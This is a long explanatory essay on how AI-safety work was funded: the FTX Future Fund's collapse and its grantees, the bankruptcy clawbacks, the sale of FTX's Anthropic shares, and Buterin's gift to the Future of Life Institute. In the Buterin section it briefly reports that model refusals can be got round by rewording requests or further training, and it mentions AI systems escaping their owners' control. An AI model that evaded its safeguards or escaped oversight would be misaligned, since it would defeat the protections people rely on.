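Only Open Philanthropy was clearly larger. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger reports that it recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022. He gives no separate figure for AI, but $350 million was for charities chosen by GiveWell, mostly in global health. That leaves about $300 million for everything else, including animal welfare and scientific research. Up to 2022, roughly 30 per cent of Open Philanthropy's money had gone to its longtermist work, which was intended to protect the long-term future and covered AI, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. If 2022 followed that pattern, those areas received about $195 million, though the true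 figure may be higher, since Berger says longtermist spending grew that year. By June, the Future Fund had approved two thirds of that estimate for a similar mix of causes.

In one spring, the field acquired a second funder nearly as large as its first. The new funder's grantmaking then slowed, with the total apparently growing by less than $30 million between June and September. But people planning projects in 2022 had good reason to base their plans on the $1 billion rather than the $160 million.

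### Ten days in November

The collapse began on 2 November, when the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's finances. Much of what Alameda owned was FTT, a token that FTX had created. On 6 November Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, said that Binance would sell its FTT. Customers then tried to withdraw billions of dollars from FTX, which no longer had the money.

On Tuesday 8 November, FTX stopped paying withdrawals and Binance signed a letter of intent to buy it. Ryan's *The (Swift) Rise and Fall of the FTX Empire* called this stunning. Binance backed out the next day.

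The Future Fund's whole team resigned on Thursday 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter, which Fortune (2022) reported the next morning, they wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" and that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" that had paid for the fund. Howcroft dates the resignation to 11 November, probably because it was already Friday in London when the letter appeared online.

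The fund had never disclosed an endowment, and its inability to pay suggests that FTX had set little or nothing aside for it. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, assured grantees that week that its donors, Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had already put some of their money in foundations, and that none of the funds Open Philanthropy directed was invested in FTX. A foundation's assets can still lose value when markets fall, but a foundation that holds its own assets can keep making grants if its founder's company fails.

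The grantees were exposed because they relied on a single company's health, which they had no way to check. Bankman-Fried neither turned away nor defected, and nobody could have kept his support by managing the relationship better, though that might perhaps have worked with Musk.

### The people who had counted on the money

Korbinian Kettnaker started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The Future Fund had awarded him $158,000 to cover fees of about £27,000 a year and a yearly stipend of £18,000. The money had not arrived by November, but he expected it in time for his first end-of-term bill. He told Howcroft that he didn't realise at first that the news about FTX concerned him. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source of funding. He found none, asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1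 February 2023.

His is the best-documented case, though it may not be typical. At least 20 researchers at leading universities, including Cornell, Princeton and Brown, had each been awarded more than $100,000, and Reuters calculated that university projects accounted for over $13 million. A salaried professor could usually continue without such a grant, perhaps with fewer students or less computing, but someone like Kettnaker couldn't because he depended on it for fees and rent.

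One American grantee told Howcroft that hundreds of university students had probably received between $10,000 and $50,000, judging from the numbers in online groups. That seems high, because by June the fund had made only 119 grants under $50,000 to all recipients, not just students, and many were for less than $10,000. The estimate could be right if it includes students paid by organisations that the fund supported, such as the summer course.

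Grantees who had already been paid worried that the bankruptcy estate would demand the money back, and some set it aside unspent.

### Emergency grants and a higher bar

Open Philanthropy was the only funder large enough to replace much of what FTX had promised, but its own available assets lost almost half their value during 2022. In November it paused most new commitments in AI, biosecurity and effective altruism, expecting the pause to last about a month. It would still honour existing commitments and make urgent grants. Karnofsky said the standard for new grants would have to rise because more projects would be competing for less money.

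Readers of his announcement disagreed about whether Open Philanthropy should try to rescue FTX's grantees. One argued that each additional dollar should now do an unusual amount of good, because the people and ideas were the same and only the money had gone. He suggested asking the Future Fund's former team which of its grants they were most enthusiastic about and starting with those. Another replied that FTX's approval did not prove that a project was worth funding, and that some of the weaker ones should close, perhaps with three months' money to help people move on.

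In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy invited requests from people who had never received their FTX grants and from people who wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. Applicants had to work in Open Philanthropy's longtermist areas, and it judged them alongside everyone else. Donors of $100,000 or more could contribute to this effort or ask Open Philanthropy to forward them suitable applications. Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, had opened its own emergency fund on 13 November, and a service to match stranded grantees with employers followed on 21 November.

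The only total Open Philanthropy has published is a modest $753,162, which it recommended to help individual grantees change their career plans. This excludes the part of the rescue that went to affected organisations, whose grants it lists separately. The total amount people requested isn't on Open Philanthropy's page, so the share it met is unknown.

The pause ended around the turn of the year, and in January 2023 Open Philanthropy described its new standard. Its staff had sorted past grants, including those made by FTX's funds, into tiers by quality. They then assumed that longtermist work would get 30 to 50 per cent of Open Philanthropy's money, worked out how much it could spend each year if that money had to last 20 to 50 years, and checked which tiers such a budget would cover. They also used a good deal of intuition to set the final cutoff. This was more careful than accepting or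 rejecting the stranded projects as a group, but some that had qualified for funding a few months earlier would no longer do so.

Smaller funders had less money to spare. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individual researchers, took about 45 per cent of its 2022 money from Open Philanthropy. Its *April 2023* (2023) grant report estimates that its new standard would have ruled out 28 per cent of its earlier 2022 grants. Even so, the fund was spending about $1 million a month that spring and had less than $1 million in reserve by July. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a 2023 survey, estimated that it would fall short by roughly $450,000 a month for the next half year. Open Philanthropy agreed to match small donors' gifts two to one, up to $3.5 million. The matching was meant to make the fund less dependent on Open Philanthropy, but it increased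 that dependence in the short run.

Open Philanthropy's grants across all causes rose to more than $750 million in 2023, according to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024). Its hiring slowed, from 38 new staff in the 2022 review to a plan for more than 20 over the following year. The grant totals include global health and animal welfare, so they don't show whether AI safety grants rose too. Individual researchers early in their careers were probably worse off than in 2022 either way, because the Future Fund had been most active in small grants and the Long-Term Future Fund was now cutting back.

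*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that the collapse cut expected longtermist funding by potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Judging by the grants the Future Fund had actually approved for AI, the field lost perhaps $30 million a year. The larger loss was of money that Bankman-Fried had talked about giving, which turned out to be largely not his. Some people had left jobs or started organisations because they expected that money, and they could not easily reverse those decisions.

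### The Anthropic shares

FTX's largest payment to anyone working on AI was an investment in Anthropic, the laboratory that Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's $580 million funding round in April 2022. About $500 million of it came from his companies, about 17 times what the Future Fund gave for AI safety in total.

The investment bought FTX's side roughly 8 per cent of Anthropic in non-voting shares, and Bankman-Fried got no seat on the board. He therefore had less formal say at Anthropic than Musk had at OpenAI, though he put in far more money. Amodei's caution about giving him votes proved valuable, because after November 2022 any voting rights would have passed to a bankruptcy estate whose duty was to FTX's creditors.

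The shares became one of the estate's best assets. The bankruptcy court allowed it to sell them in February 2024, and it did so in two stages:

- In March 2024 it agreed to sell about two thirds of the holding for $884 million. The largest buyer, at around $500 million, was a company owned by Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of Abu Dhabi.
- By early June it had sold the rest to a group of investment firms and other buyers for about $450 million.

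The estate received a little over $1.3 billion for shares that had cost $500 million. The money went towards repaying FTX's customers and other creditors, and none of it was set aside for AI safety. Anthropic's value has since risen so far that the buyers did much better than the estate.

Anthropic lost nothing when FTX failed, because it had received its money in full the previous spring and the estate preferred selling the shares to trying to reverse the investment. Grants promised by the Future Fund became worthless the day the donor failed, and grants already paid gave the estate no shares to sell instead of trying to recover the money. In effect, bankruptcy law treated Anthropic, which had sold shares, better than the charities that had accepted gifts from the same source.

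It is hard to judge how much Anthropic needed Bankman-Fried. In April 2022 it had no product on sale, and another investor willing to put in half a billion dollars without voting rights would have been very hard to find. Without him, Anthropic would more likely have trained smaller models for a year or so, or accepted a partner that wanted more control. Google invested about $300 million within months of FTX's collapse, which suggests that others were willing, but investors' interest in such companies had grown enormously after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

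## After FTX: repayment demands and damage to reputation

FTX's bankruptcy estate asked many charities that FTX had funded to return the money. Its lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies. By May 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court.

### How a clawback works

A clawback is a bankruptcy estate's legal demand for the return of money that a company paid out before it went bankrupt. Without clawbacks, the owner of a failing company could pay friends first or give its assets away, leaving less for everyone else. US law gives the estate two main ways to reverse a payment.

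The first covers preferences, which are payments on existing debts, made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy, that leave one creditor better off than the others. For insiders such as directors, the period is a year. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, so its 90 days began on 13 August. The rule spreads the losses among creditors, and it applies even if the recipient did nothing wrong. It affects suppliers and lenders more often than charities, because a gift doesn't usually repay a debt.

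Charities have more to fear from the law on fraudulent transfers, which reaches back two years under the federal bankruptcy code and usually four under state laws that the estate can also use. Despite the name, the recipient need not have taken part in any fraud. The estate has to prove one of two things:

- The company made the payment with actual intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors.
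- The company was insolvent and did not get reasonably equivalent value in return.

A gift almost always meets the second half of that second test. Good faith protects a recipient only up to the value of what the recipient gave the company. A caterer who fed FTX's staff could keep a fair price for the food, but a charity that spent its grant on AI research had given nothing to FTX or its creditors. Recipients also cannot defend themselves on the grounds that they have already spent the money.

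Congress softened these rules for charities in 1998, but only for gifts from individuals and only when the estate relies on the second test. FTX's grants came largely from companies, and its founder's fraud made the first test relevant too.

People who think the law is unfair to charities point out that a nonprofit may have spent the money honestly, long before anyone suspected the donor. Defenders of the law reply that the charity at least got some use from the money, while the donor's victims got none. They add that a much shorter time limit for reclaiming gifts would tempt the owner of a failing company to give its cash to his favourite causes instead of leaving it for creditors. Their argument is hard to answer in FTX's case, because the Future Fund made all its grants in the nine months before the collapse.

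The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, so its deadline passed in November 2024. A demand letter did not extend the deadline, but a recipient could sign an agreement to extend it. Grantees abroad could be less sure they were safe, and one in New Zealand thought the limit there was six years. Suits filed before the deadline continued. *3 Escape FTX Recovery Trust's $27M Clawback Suit In Del* (Sullivan, 2025) reports that a judge dropped three defendants from one of them in December 2025.

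The estate's lawyers started with the largest donations and worked down, and they concluded that pursuing the smallest would cost more than it would recover. Even so, many people with grants under $50,000 received letters. Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow’s Mite* describes its author's experience as a small grantee funded to find and train research analysts. The grant fell outside the 90-day window, but that alone did not make it safe, since claims for fraudulent transfers go back further. The author waited for the estate to ask for the money, and eventually decided that the unspent portion, about $6,000, was stolen and had to go either to FTX's victims or to charity. Another grantee waited for the deadline to pass and then gave the whole grant away.

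### What the demands cost three organisations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI alignment, had the easiest time. FTX's foundation gave it $1.25 million in 2022. After the collapse, ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC set it aside and returned it in 2024, minus legal and administrative expenses.

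ARC called the decision "particularly straightforward" because it still had most of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started. It also reserved the right to reconsider if FTX's customers unexpectedly got all their money back. That nearly happened, but ARC still paid. According to Fortune (2025), the estate's advisers first expected to repay only part of what customers were owed, but they found missing assets, sold the Anthropic shares and benefited from a recovery in cryptocurrency prices. Repayments were based on prices from 11 November 2022, so customers who had held bitcoin missed its later rise.

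The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Dan Hendrycks's organisation, depended far more on FTX. It was founded in April 2022 and received at least $6.5 million from FTX between May and September. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety* lists total revenue of $6.66 million for that year, nearly all of it therefore from FTX. Without that money, CAIS would have had about $160,000 to cover expenses of $817,000. By the end of the year it had spent only a small part of the grant, so it could repay most of it, but it had almost no other income to fund its work.

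On 25 October 2023 the estate asked the Delaware bankruptcy court for a subpoena requiring CAIS to provide information about the payments and any contracts (Bloomberg Law, *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information*, 2023). CAIS had turned down an earlier request, according to the filing quoted in PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. Bankruptcy courts can order this kind of disclosure before anyone has sued. The motion shows that the estate was examining the grants, but it doesn't establish misconduct by CAIS or how much CAIS eventually paid.

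CAIS survived because it found another rich donor. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave it $9.2 million in 2023, according to Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. That was about 70 per cent of the $13 million in grants that tax filings record for CAIS in 2023 and 2024. CAIS still depended on one dominant donor, though Good Ventures' money was already in a foundation.

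The dispute with Lightcone Infrastructure went furthest. Lightcone runs LessWrong, the forum Eliezer Yudkowsky started, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in a former hotel in Berkeley. Lightcone received about $4 million in FTX grants in 2022 and had spent or committed nearly all of it by November. Its director, Oliver Habryka, says he asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023 for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts.

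Habryka did not answer some of the estate's early letters. He spent months choosing a lawyer, and the lawyers he interviewed told him to wait, because anything he said might be used against him. He later thought this had been a mistake. Lightcone then offered about $700,000, most of the roughly $900,000 it had. The estate rejected the offer and made no counteroffer.

FTX Trading and Alameda Research sued on 13 May 2024. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists the case as one of fraudulent transfer. The defendants included Lightcone, a company named after Lightcone's hotel, and the Center for Applied Rationality, the charity that Lightcone was legally part of.

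The FTX estate demanded about $5 million. Of this, $1 million was a deposit that FTX had put up for the purchase of the hotel. Habryka says Lightcone never owned this money. The sale went through on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and by the time the deposit was due back, nobody at FTX was there to receive it. When the estate sued, the company that had handled the sale still held the deposit.

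The two sides settled later in 2024 for $1.7 million, which Lightcone Infrastructure describes as around half of what it had received. It puts its legal fees at another 15 per cent, which would be roughly $600,000. Altogether, the dispute cost Lightcone about three times what it had first offered and took most of Habryka's energy for a year.

After Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, Habryka wanted to create a successor in Berkeley for open-ended research on humanity's future. He postponed the idea until the lawsuit was over, because it put Lightcone's assets at risk and made Lightcone a poor home for a new institute.

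Lightcone could not have paid the settlement alone. Jaan Tallinn and the organisation behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided the $1.7 million, partly as an advance. Tallinn planned to pay only half of any future grants the fund recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million. In effect, Lightcone was using future donations to pay for work it had done in 2022.

Lightcone's yearly budget fell from $8 million to $3 million. FTX was only part of the reason. Good Ventures had also stopped funding Lightcone, partly out of concern for Moskovitz's reputation. But FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and Lightcone had bought a hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. It still owed $1 million a year in interest on the property. *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (Habryka, 2025) asked for another $2 million to get through 2026.

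### Why some recipients repaid everything

Other recipients reached very different settlements. The American and British arms of Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, repaid everything FTX had given them in 2022. In return, the estate dropped its claim to about $2.7 million that the American arm had received in 2018 and 2019, some of it more than four years before the bankruptcy. According to the settlement filing, as cited in a comment in a thread by Habryka, it would have been uneconomical to sue many of the smaller groups to which the American arm had passed FTX money. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative announced that it had also returned all its FTX money in a settlement.

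GiveWell had passed its $1.5 million on to charities in May 2022, before FTX collapsed. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the fund that had channeled the money to it each repay half, minus their costs. GiveWell paid its part from its own unrestricted money, and the agreement protected the charities from any demand for repayment. Outside the field, Stanford University said it would return all its gifts from FTX, which totaled about $5.5 million and were mostly for pandemic research, according to Fortune (2023).

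| Recipient | Received from FTX | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures (US) | $25.2 million, of which $22.5 million in 2022 | $22.5 million |
| Stanford University | About $5.5 million | All of it |
| Lightcone | About $4 million | $1.7 million |
| GiveWell | $1.5 million, through another fund | $625,000 |
| ARC | $1.25 million | $1.25 million, less expenses |

Recipients that still had the money, or could raise it, generally repaid all of it. Lightcone had spent its grants and repaid less than half. Its lack of money gave it some bargaining power, because the FTX estate had little to gain from pushing an organisation into bankruptcy, but the dispute still brought Lightcone closer to ruin than any other recipient.

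The repayment demands took much less from AI safety than the loss of future grants did. ARC and Lightcone together repaid just under $3 million, about a tenth of what FTX's foundation had given for AI. CAIS's $6.5 million could have raised that total considerably. For other grantees, the main effect was two years of caution. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* warned in December 2022 that much of the money might have to go back, and a careful grantee could not rule this out until the deadline passed.

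### Effective altruism's reputation and AI safety's

FTX's collapse hurt effective altruism more clearly than it hurt AI safety. Bankman-Fried had been the movement's most famous donor, but few people outside the field knew he had also paid for AI research.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, surveyed effective altruists in December 2022. Their satisfaction with the community had fallen slightly. Over 30 per cent had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders and public figures, while most still trusted its organisations. The real loss of trust was probably larger, because the people most disgusted by the scandal may not have answered a survey for effective altruists.

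Lightcone Infrastructure reported in late 2024 that the collapse had reduced online activity on practically everything connected to effective altruism. It thought that the EA Forum and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had lost more than LessWrong, which deals mainly with AI. Many measures of activity on LessWrong peaked in 2023, the year after the collapse, which Lightcone attributed to the release of ChatGPT and to Yudkowsky's articles about the danger of AI, including one in TIME. These are one organisation's impressions of others, but they are consistent with the survey.

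Public concern about AI rose quickly in the same months. In December 2022, a month after FTX failed, the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 38 per cent were more concerned than excited. When it asked 11,201 adults the following summer, the figure was 52 per cent. FTX's failure evidently did not stop the public from worrying about AI, but the question did not cover the people who warn about it, so the rise does not prove that they kept the public's trust.

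CAIS is a good test of the damage to reputation, since FTX had provided nearly all its first year's income. The heads of the leading laboratories still signed its extinction statement in May 2023. The estate's motion against CAIS became public five months later, and Good Ventures gave it $9.2 million the same year. In 2024 both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI bill that CAIS's political arm had co-sponsored. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how they were used. Any damage the FTX connection did to CAIS's standing with lawmakers was not enough to stop them from passing the bill.

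Lightcone suffered more in the press. In June 2024, Protos reported that the estate wanted back $5 million that had allegedly helped to buy a hotel used by "right-wing fringe groups", and linked the hotel to rationalism and effective altruism. Lightcone maintains that FTX never gave it money directly for the campus. This is true of the grants, but FTX did put up the deposit for the purchase. Lightcone's supporters stayed with it, and the fundraiser it launched later that year raised at least $1.6 million.

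Opponents of AI regulation could now argue that the field's warnings came from a movement whose chief donor was a fraudster. About two weeks after Bankman-Fried's conviction in November 2023, OpenAI's board, two of whose members had ties to effective altruism, dismissed Sam Altman. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, publicly blamed the directors' belief in effective altruism, which he called a religion. His complaint was about the board, but an association with effective altruism was more damaging than it would have been two years earlier.

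Later attacks relied less on FTX. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of frightening people to win regulation that suited it. That accusation concerned Anthropic's commercial interests and would have been just as easy to make if Bankman-Fried had been honest. Peter Thiel based his lectures that autumn on scripture. The scandal seems to have made existing opponents more scornful, but it is harder to find people it turned against regulation.

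Stanford's experience suggests why the damage was uneven. Stanford took more FTX money than Lightcone did and employed both of Bankman-Fried's parents, yet few people concluded that pandemic research was a fraud. Effective altruism had presented Bankman-Fried as an example of its ideas at work, so his crimes raised doubts about those ideas as well as the money.

### What leaders had heard about Bankman-Fried

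In March 2023 TIME reported that several of Bankman-Fried's colleagues at Alameda had fallen out with him and left in 2018. Some of them had warned leading effective altruists, including William MacAskill, that he was dishonest and reckless in running the company. MacAskill later joined the Future Fund's team.

These warnings did not reveal the fraud at FTX, which was founded in 2019. Professional investors with far better access to the accounts also missed the fraud, so it would be unfair to blame a philosopher for missing it.

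Leaders did not need to suspect a crime to be more careful. Former colleagues had called Bankman-Fried untrustworthy, which was a good reason to ask for money in advance, keep him from becoming the movement's public face and warn grantees not to rely on promises. Complaints after a business quarrel are hard to judge, and FTX's later success seemed to prove the complainers wrong, but this excuse weakens as the amounts grow. A charity can reasonably accept $50,000 from someone with a mixed reputation, but building half a field's plans on that person's fortune calls for a much closer look.

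Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, and Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures published only a summary of the findings, and the lack of such evidence does not settle whether leaders had ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried's character. Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from the American board in 2023, wrote in 2024 that leaders had made serious mistakes before and after the collapse and had not dealt with them.

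MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, who had both worked for the Future Fund, left Effective Ventures' boards. Effective Ventures also decided to split the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and its other projects into separate organisations with their own boards. A claim against one would then no longer threaten the others' money, as FTX's had. The new arrangement makes it less likely that the same few people will help run both the funder and the recipient of a grant, but it gives the boards no new way to check where a donor's money comes from.

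## Vitalik Buterin and the Future of Life Institute: a gift the donor later disowned

Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift to FLI arrived all at once, whereas many of FTX's grantees had relied on promised money. FLI sold the donated cryptocurrency for about $500 million. By March 2026 Buterin disagreed with much of what FLI was doing, but the money had belonged to FLI for nearly five years, so he could only criticise.

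### The Shiba Inu tokens

In August 2020 an anonymous developer called Ryoshi created Shiba Inu, one of several joke cryptocurrencies with dog names. Ryoshi issued a quadrillion tokens and gave half to Buterin, who hadn't asked for any. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*, quote Ryoshi's explanation that "there is no greatness without vulnerability", meaning that the coin would survive as long as Buterin didn't sell. Buterin saw the gift as a marketing gimmick that let the makers advertise that he owned half the supply.

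In early 2021 the price of Buterin's dog-themed coins soared, and they were soon worth more than $1 billion on paper. He expected a crash and hurried to sell. Malwa (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*, describes how Buterin phoned his stepmother in Canada and had her read out a 78-digit number from a paper in his closet. He added it to a second number kept in his backpack, presumably to rebuild the key to his wallet. He exchanged what he could for ether, Ethereum's currency, and gave $50 million to GiveWell. MIRI got 1,050 ether, worth roughly $3.8 million at the time.

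He could not sell most of the tokens so easily. By his account, he gave half of the rest to CryptoRelief, a fund for India's COVID-19 crisis, and half to FLI. Those halves exclude the roughly 410 trillion tokens that, according to U.Today, he destroyed, so his gifts and sales together came from less than a fifth of his original holding.

Buterin reasonably expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for its share, because there were few buyers. When he announced his gift to the Indian fund CryptoRelief in May, the price of Shiba Inu fell by a third, and the head of the exchange Crypto.com told McGregor and colleagues that the market could not absorb so many tokens. FLI nevertheless raised about twenty times Buterin's upper estimate. CryptoRelief did nearly as well, collecting about $430 million from all its donors by that October. In both cases the cash came from speculators still buying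 a joke currency. Some existing holders were furious with Buterin for giving the tokens away.

### Why the gift has two prices

The gift is usually valued at about $665 million, which appears to be the market value of the tokens when FLI received them. American charities report a gift at its fair value when they receive it, whatever it later sells for. FLI reported $670.5 million in contributions for 2021, which leaves about $5 million from all other donors.

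FLI then sold at lower prices. According to ProPublica, it lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and another $90 million in 2022. Subtracting the first loss from $665 million leaves about $541 million, and subtracting both leaves about $451 million. Buterin's figure of $500 million is between the two, so it is consistent with FLI's filings. The higher figure is more accurate if FLI had already moved most of the proceeds into ordinary investments by 2022, when share and bond prices also fell.

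Malwa's headline about a "$1 billion AI policy war chest" roughly doubles the correct figure because it includes the half of the tokens that went to India.

### From volunteers to a $46 million budget

FLI had been shrinking before the gift. It spent $3 million in 2018 but less than $500,000 in 2020, when it reported no salaries. Open Philanthropy gave it $176,000 for general support that year, equal to more than a third of its income.

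Soon after Buterin's gift, FLI announced a multi-year, $25 million grants programme for work on reducing extreme risks. It included AI safety fellowships for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, which FLI named after Buterin. The programme's budget was more than fifty times what FLI spent in 2020, but only about a twentieth of the new money.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end |
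|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) looks almost broke at the end of 2022 because it had probably moved most of the money to a related organisation. FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 list $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director. This foundation is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure. All other donors together gave about $37,000. FLI's *Finances* web page attributes the same income to "our funds functioning as an endowment". An endowment is money a charity invests to pay for its work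 over many years.

The same arrangement explains the $21.1 million in contributions that FLI reported to the tax authorities for 2024. An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* puts that year's income from individual and new donors at only $85,000, with the endowment covering the rest.

If nearly all of the $379 million went into the endowment, and everything FLI has received since came out of it, about $300 million would remain before investment gains or losses. That would last six to seven years at the 2025 rate, or less if FLI's other sister organisations also draw on it.

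### FLI's political work

FLI began hiring political staff in the year of the gift. Its highest-paid employee in 2021 was its director of US and international policy. By 2024, three of its six highest-paid people worked on policy or communications.

FLI's best-known campaign was the pause letter of March 2023. It had also been lobbying in Brussels over the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. NEWS.am, relaying a Politico report, reported that FLI had influenced some of the Act's most disputed parts over the objections of Google and Microsoft. The article describes FLI as backed by Elon Musk, although Buterin's gift was about fifty times Musk's pledge.

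In 2025 FLI spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, about three times as much as the year before. Its grants to other charities also roughly tripled, to $26.7 million, and their share of the budget rose from 49 to 58 per cent. FLI therefore did not cut its grants to pay for its campaigns, though some of the grants may fund advocacy.

FLI has also looked for allies outside the AI safety field. Its declaration of AI policy priorities, which included keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable, won support from Steve Bannon on the right and Bernie Sanders on the left. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reports research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, which found that the public worries less about existential risk from AI than about job losses and harm to relationships. A campaign about control and accountability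 can appeal to people who would not respond to talk of extinction.

### What Buterin objected to

Buterin explained his position in a long post on X on 13 March 2026. He was answering people who kept linking him to FLI's policy work because of his gift, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*.

Buterin wrote that in 2021 FLI had shown him a "comprehensive roadmap" for dealing with all the major existential risks, including biological and nuclear ones. It also covered work for peace and what he called "pro-epistemics", or helping people find the truth when others try to mislead them. He said FLI had since gone through an "internal pivot" and made cultural and political action its main method. He had raised his concerns with FLI several times before going public.

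FLI's early political hiring complicates Buterin's account, because it means any pivot began within months of the gift. His description of the roadmap seems to be the only public one, so it is hard to judge how far FLI has departed from the roadmap. A plan to reduce nuclear or biological risk would normally involve some work with governments, but his complaint is mainly that politics has come to dominate FLI's work.

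His broader worry was that large, well-funded political campaigns can provoke a backlash and produce controls that are "authoritarian and fragile", even unintentionally. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes his main example, biological weapons. He said FLI's primary approach was to build safeguards into AI models and machines that make genetic material, so that they refuse dangerous requests. People can get around a model's refusals by wording requests cleverly or training the model further. Anyone who relies entirely on such safeguards will be tempted to ban open-source AI, since nobody can stop users from altering a model they have downloaded. The next temptation is to help "one good-guy AI company to establish global dominance" and keep everyone else behind. Buterin thought this would make enemies of the rest of the world.

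He added that governments usually exempt their own national security agencies when they restrict a dangerous technology, though those agencies can be a source of the danger. The AI Act, for example, does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. This objection is hard to answer, because such exemptions cover some of the most dangerous users.

The argument that safeguards lead to one dominant company is weaker. A safeguard that experts can defeat may still stop a less capable attacker, and a government can require companies to screen orders for genetic material without banning open-source AI. FLI also shows no sign of wanting one company to dominate. In 2023 it called for every leading laboratory to pause, and no company scored above a C+ in its 2026 safety index. Buterin praised FLI's cross-party declaration and its research on preventing AI from concentrating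 power, so he criticized its strategy more than its goals.

### What he funds instead

Buterin prefers an approach he calls d/acc, in which "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or democratic and "acc" for acceleration. It aims to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, so that society can survive dangerous inventions without putting one authority in charge of them. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, lists secure hardware and pandemic detection among his priorities. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that he recently committed about $40 million to research on secure hardware and related systems for privacy and cybersecurity. FLI spent more than that in 2025.

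Better computer security would help against criminals, governments and AI systems that had escaped their owners' control. Detecting a pandemic early is useful even if AI played no part in causing it. Neither requires a treaty or gives a government new powers it could abuse.

But defences take years to build and install. According to Buterin, FLI says it changed its method because AGI is approaching quickly, unlike in 2021, and it must act aggressively to counter the large AI companies' lobbying budgets. If AGI is that close, much of the hardware Buterin is paying for could arrive too late. It is also unclear how much secure computers would protect people from an AI far more capable than humans, since it could still use persuasion or money. If AGI is further off, defences have time to work and Buterin's fear of hasty laws carries more weight.

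FLI did not immediately respond when CoinDesk, which published Malwa's report, asked about the gift and Buterin's concerns. On its website, FLI describes the gift as "unconditional" and says that Buterin, its largest donor by far, has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Buterin had said much the same, and he posted only to stop people from holding him responsible for FLI's policies.

### Independence from the donor

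Buterin still wants to reduce the risks from AI, so he has not reversed his position. He did not quite defect either, since he had no continuing support to withdraw and his hardware projects do not compete with FLI the way xAI competes with OpenAI. FLI's budget nearly tripled in 2025, and his later criticism could not take away any of the money that funded it. FLI's funding was therefore much more secure than that of MIRI, which had depended on Open Philanthropy to renew its grants.

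The endowment also lets FLI turn down money. It refuses gifts from companies trying to build AGI, and names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. If FLI needed their donations, it would find it harder to publish low grades for their safety work.

This freedom also removes a check on FLI's judgement. FLI has little need to persuade any donor that its campaigns work, so it could pursue a mistaken strategy for years before the money ran out. It could also pursue a sound strategy that donors disliked, and Buterin isn't right about how to spend the money just because he made it. But someone should be able to ask hard questions about a budget of $46 million, and at FLI that job falls mainly to the board. The five directors listed on its 2024 tax filing are the five people who founded it ten years earlier. In 2025 FLI paid one director a salary of about $471,000 and another about $333,000 in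 consulting fees.

One of the five is Jaan Tallinn, who has also given money to FLI and votes on its decisions. Buterin gave far more but does not have a vote.

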